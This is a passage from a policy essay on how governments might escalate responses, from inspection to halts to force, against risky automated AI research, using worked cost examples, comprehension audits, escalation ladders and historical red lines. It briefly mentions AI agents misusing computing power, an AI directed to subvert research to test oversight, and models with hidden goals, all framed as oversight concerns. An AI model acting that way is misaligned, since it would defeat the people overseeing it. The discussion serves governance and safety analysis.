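Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a project is dangerous. In made-up units, an inspection costs 1 and averts 100 of harm if the danger is real. An ordered halt costs 100 and averts 500, and force costs 250 and averts 800. The expected net benefits are then

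- inspection: 100p − 1
- halt: 500p − 100
- force: 800p − 250.

| Probability of danger | Inspection | Halt | Force | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −97.5 | −246 | do nothing |
| 10% | 9 | −50 | −170 | inspection |
| 30% | 29 | 50 | −10 | halt |
| 60% | 59 | 200 | 230 | force |

The best choice changes from doing nothing to inspection at 1%, to a halt at about 25% and to force at 50%. Each measure has to do better than the next milder one. A halt would break even at 20%, but an inspection is better at that level. The halt averts 400 more units of harm than the inspection and costs 99 more, so it becomes the better choice when 400p is greater than 99.

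The evidence can therefore grow gradually while the response changes at definite points, and no single step in automation has to look alarming by itself. The exact position of each point matters less than it would for a bright line, because the responses on either side of it are about equally good there. Ordering the halt at a probability of 24% loses only about 3 units, whereas relying on inspection at 60% loses 141. Officials also don't have to agree on the probability, since one who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 20% should both send inspectors.

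In the earlier false-alarm example, about 30% of the alarms were real, which on these numbers is enough to warrant a halt but not force. Inspections raised that share to 81%, which would make force worthwhile on the same numbers, though the law of self-defence would probably still forbid it.

A foreign government usually cannot order a halt. If it can choose only between inspection and force, force becomes the better choice at about 36%. If it cannot inspect, that threshold falls to about 31%. Having milder options makes a government less likely to use the severe one. The results also depend heavily on the costs. If the risk of a wider war raised the cost of force to 500, force would cost 400 more than a halt and avert only 300 more, so a government that could order a halt should never use force, even if certain of the danger.

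### Indicators without a fixed score

Officials would have to estimate the probability from what they can observe. For their automation threshold, Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code AI agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. Companies would strengthen their controls step by step as these indicators rose.

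For the threshold at which AI could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, they add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous abilities. But they don't set a metric. A developer can see when progress has levelled off, but while progress is still rising gently, nobody can be confident that the rise will continue. Forecasting whether it will takes many kinds of evidence, which are hard to specify in advance.

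In the earlier model of software progress, for example, the second doubling takes 4.6 months if progress is fading (r = 0.8) and 3.5 months if it is accelerating (r = 1.2). After about eight months, observers would have to use noisy data to distinguish the two cases by a difference of about five weeks.

Clymer and colleagues' thresholds trigger no response, but the researchers name safeguards that companies should have ready before reaching them. Before AI automates most of a company's research, people there should understand how the company trains and tests its systems, and have tools to catch AI agents misusing computing power. Before rapid improvement becomes possible, the company should be able to protect its software from well-resourced thieves and from the AI itself. The company should also quickly tell its home government about any catastrophic risk, including one from a model it uses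 only internally.

They add that governments might need new legal powers to intervene rapidly where this is "clearly critical to safety". This standard is open-ended, and it is hard to meet when nobody can say what score would satisfy it.

### Mandatory reporting

A government can follow such indicators only if companies share them. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

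Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development and asks how its leaders would hear about danger in time. The technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability from a fixed list or effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, had grown by a set amount. At the time, OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

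A rule based on effective compute requires more frequent reports when research speeds up. In the earlier example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a company that reported at every doubling would report about every four months. If progress went ten times faster, it would report every 11 or 12 days. At that pace, a company that reported only quarterly would let about eight doublings pass between reports. However, government officials would have to read each report, and they would have little time to consider it before the next one arrived.

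Companies could report on automation too. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level at which it would accept limits, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They also discuss a proposal by Chan and co-authors that companies direct an AI to subvert their research and see whether their oversight catches it. A government could use such results to decide where to inspect first, without settling what level of automation is too high.

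### Testing whether people still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring instead whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. Independent auditors inside each leading laboratory would pick pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and question the people responsible. Each meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors would give short notice to prevent cramming, and nobody could use AI to work out the answers.

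Between them, the people responsible must thoroughly understand how they designed the work, how its software behaves and why they made the main decisions, and they must be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

If developers cannot show that they understand a piece of their work, they must stop developing it, and the company must withhold any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until they can. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw its earlier releases. The company can appeal.

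An employee at the sign-off lab who approves everything unread would fail such an audit, while the assisted lab would pass if its people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without comprehension as meaningless, and their test would help define the "explicit human approval and assistance" that the Beijing scientists asked for.

Auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

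1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A single failure is weak evidence of a wider problem, though, because 17 audits at the 5% rate still have a 58% chance of finding at least one. The number of failures is more informative, since 17 audits would find about four on average in a laboratory with the 25% rate and about one in a laboratory with the 5% rate. This is a good reason to make the consequences grow with repeated failures.

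Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations to see whether human attention is already declining. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 for changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many for other changes. The cause is uncertain because comments also fell where the researchers detected no AI, though some of that code probably involved AI that left no trace. Leading companies may also review their private code differently.

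No laboratory has tried these audits, and the grading rules are untested. A company could pass every audit and still build a dangerous model, because people can understand how they trained a model without knowing whether it has hidden goals. The audits would also slow research, because people need time to understand the work. A company in a race would therefore be tempted to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues think an outside mandate that binds all competing laboratories would be the best protection against this.

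### The escalation ladder

An auditor cannot suspend the work of a foreign laboratory. For rival states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt sabotage
4. physical attacks on data centres or their power plants
5. broader hostilities.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the ladder of responses clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also think milder steps would let a state show its growing alarm before it did anything drastic. If the rival then fortified its project and refused to negotiate, they would take this as ample confirmation of hostile intent. But a country that has just suffered sabotage might well protect its data centres regardless of what it was running in them.

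Covert sabotage is a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues value it partly because it can leave few signs of an attack, but a rival that blames an ordinary fault won't know it has been warned. If the rival does discover the sabotage, it has to guess who was responsible and what they objected to.

The ladder also ranks responses without matching them to evidence. A state could know every step and still not know whether its own research justified the first or the fourth. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining escalation thresholds one of AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and need continual adjustment rather than a single solution.

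### Ambiguity and probing

Hendrycks and Khoja accept a loose match between evidence and response because they think states can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it in talks. If the talks fail, an early act of sabotage can itself show a rival that it has gone too far. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though the threshold for nuclear retaliation is vague. They also note that tax law is one of the few areas of law without open terms, and they consider it particularly fragile.

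Tax law does contain open terms. American companies may deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax. But legislators combined precise rules with broad ones that catch people who exploit the precise rules, so tax law is a better argument for combining the two than for relying on vague rules. As for the power grid, rivals have tested what they can do without provoking retaliation. In 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict.

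Another calculation in made-up units shows when ambiguity works. Suppose a rival has automated half of its research. It knows only that another state will respond when the share reaches some whole percentage from 51 to 100, each equally likely. Every further percentage point is worth 1 unit to the rival, and the response would cost it 20. The first step has a 1 in 50 chance of setting off the response, for an expected cost of

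20 ÷ 50 = 0.4,

so the rival takes it. The risk of each step grows as fewer possibilities remain. At 80% the next step would cost as much as it gains, and the rival stops. But there was a 60% chance of setting off the response before it got that far. An announced line at 81% would have stopped the rival in the same place without a clash, provided that it believed the threat and both sides could measure the share.

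If the rival would lose more than 50 units from the response, it does not take even the first step. Ambiguity can therefore work well when the threat is nuclear retaliation, as in the cyber example, but it encourages probing when the likely response is mild, as on the lower steps of the ladder. A state could threaten a harsher response, but the rival might not believe that the state would start a war over one percentage point.

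### Conspicuous limits

Thomas Schelling's observation about poison gas was part of a broader account of how enemies can keep to a limit they have never agreed on. Each side has to choose a limit that it expects the other to expect. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that they tend to settle on one that stands out, which game theorists now call a focal point. If a retreating army stops at a river, both sides will see why. If it stops anywhere else, it is unclear where the retreat will end. A negotiator who has come down from 60% to 50% can likewise hold firm, but if the negotiator drops to 49%, the other side will expect further concessions.

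Schelling proposed a test in which several people must each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without talking to each other, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They might well agree on "none", but probably not on a particular size of bomb or list of targets. If the question were about automated AI research, people would probably match more often on "never without people" than on "at most 90% of tasks".

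The non-use of nuclear weapons is Schelling's main example of such a limit. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted in 1953 to break down what Dulles called a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Dulles had a point, since by the end of the 1950s some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. But the convention survived. The Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in its long and damaging war in Afghanistan, and Schelling remembered no public discussion that it might.

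Schelling adds that such beliefs partly make themselves true, in extracts from his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If everyone expects the first use of a nuclear weapon to bring rapid escalation, escalation becomes more likely and leaders become more reluctant to use one. The line doesn't have to mark the exact point where the physical danger begins.

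People who valued the convention also opposed small exceptions to it. American arms controllers rejected a scheme to generate clean electricity from tiny underground nuclear explosions, and opponents of using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours feared that the world would get used to them. Schelling compared their argument to the one against allowing a recovering alcoholic "one little drink". He also warned that someone who dislikes an all-or-none limit may breach it when little is at stake, to make the next breach easier.

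AI research already has small exceptions to the limit "never without people". According to Bodkin and colleagues, open-source projects have demonstrated fully automated research loops in which no person reviews the intermediate results. These projects are far too small to be a dangerous recursion, but they are autonomous AI research. A government that wanted the limit to become as firm as the nuclear convention might have to object to them, which would hinder some harmless work. If it exempted small projects, it would need to define "small", and the limit would be much less simple.

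Another difference is that the whole world would know about a nuclear attack within hours, whereas outsiders might never notice the first fully autonomous project at a large company. In this respect, full autonomy is a good focal point for a government with inspectors but a much poorer one for a foreign rival.

Rivals may find it easier to apply Schelling's idea to their responses. "No physical attacks on data centres" is about as simple as "no nuclear weapons", and a breach would be obvious. Two governments that cannot agree on when AI research becomes too dangerous could still recognise that limit on their responses. It would weaken MAIM's threat at the top of the escalation ladder but also reduce the risk that a dispute over sabotage becomes a war.

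### Acting under pressure

A government that relies on judgement may change its mind about how much risk is acceptable when it has to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought before the first atomic test that the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million.

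The worked example shows how discretion can weaken without any change in policy. Suppose a government that can only inspect or order a halt begins to worry about its lead and raises its estimate of a halt's cost from 100 units to 200. A halt then becomes worthwhile only at about 50%, not 25%. The officials can still sincerely say that they are weighing costs against benefits. If they had written down the 25% figure beforehand, the change would at least be visible.

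Announcing a line does not solve this problem, because leaders still have to decide whether to enforce it. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line for the United States, as quoted by The Century Foundation. He did not specify how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch" or exactly what would follow. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and responded by promising more support to the rebels.

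That August, a sarin attack on a rebel-held suburb of Damascus killed 1,400 people, as Taddonio (2015) recounts in *The President Blinked*. The White House was highly confident that Assad's government was responsible. Obama asked Congress to authorise limited airstrikes. In a speech on 10 September, he said the strikes would deter Assad from using such weapons again and show that the world would not tolerate their use (quoted in Ballotpedia's *The Obama administration on Syria, 2009-2017*). Before Congress decided, Russia helped arrange for Syria to give up its chemical arsenal, and the strikes never took place.

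The removal of Syria's declared weapons was complete by June 2014. VOA reported that Obama's former adviser Susan Rice credited the agreement with removing Syria's known weapons in a way that force never could have. But the State Department had found in 2016 that Syria was violating the Chemical Weapons Convention and might still have chemical weapons. In 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people, and the United States, under President Trump, struck a Syrian air base.

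People still disagree about whether Obama should have struck Syria in 2013. According to The Washington Institute's *Red Line Revisited*, he was "very proud" of his decision not to strike, and his officials argued that the threat had opened the way to diplomacy. His former adviser Phil Gordon thought the United States should have responded with force. Defense Priorities doubts that a strike would have changed Assad's behaviour much.

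The red line therefore had some effect, though not the one most people had expected. A similar partial success with AI could be more dangerous, because the United States had another chance to respond to Syria in 2017, and there may be no second chance after a recursion. Obama also sought authority from Congress only after the attack. A government that expects to have weeks rather than years to respond should obtain its legal powers before anyone crosses the line.

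### Early lines and later judgement

A government can combine the two approaches by choosing between a rule and a standard separately for each response. For example, it can set a clear line early that automatically triggers an inspection when crossed. Officials then use the inspectors' findings to decide on anything more severe.

As with the compute thresholds, a crude line is good enough if crossing it triggers only a mild response. The line could be an amount of computing power, the share of research that is automated, or both. Suppose 40 projects cross it and only one is dangerous. In the worked example's units, inspecting all of them would cost 40 and avert 100 in harm, while halting all of them would cost 4,000 and avert 500.

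Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar separation, with the thresholds for reporting an ability well below those for pausing development. The gap has to leave enough time for inspectors to do their work and officials to decide. If that takes as long as METR's review of Anthropic's July models, an inspection threshold set just below a dangerous level of ability will be of little use.

Decisions about severe responses would still be exposed to pressure. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject major steps, and technical staff could call an emergency pause. The design also fixes some risk thresholds for a halt in advance, so it does not leave everything to judgement. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to show that continuing was safe before starting the next stage.

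When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Uncertainty and delay favour the developer if officials must prove danger before they can stop a project, and favour caution if the developer must prove safety. Requiring developers to prove safety is a sensible default close to the danger, because a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken halt, which would delay the project by months. Earlier on, this requirement would hold up a great deal of harmless research, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe.

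Inspections may also fail to settle the question, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. If the probability remains around 25%, the worked example gives no strong reason to choose between a halt and further inspection, and a short pause while inspectors gather more evidence might be better than either. But if repeated inspections find nothing, officials may start to treat them as a formality, like the employee who approves everything.

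The mixed design is much harder to apply abroad. A state cannot send inspectors into another country without its consent, so crossing an early line would have to trigger something milder, such as a duty to consult when either state builds a data centre above an agreed size. The later stage is also riskier, because a rival that cannot predict when another state will use force has good reason to hide its research, which leaves the officials who must decide with less evidence.
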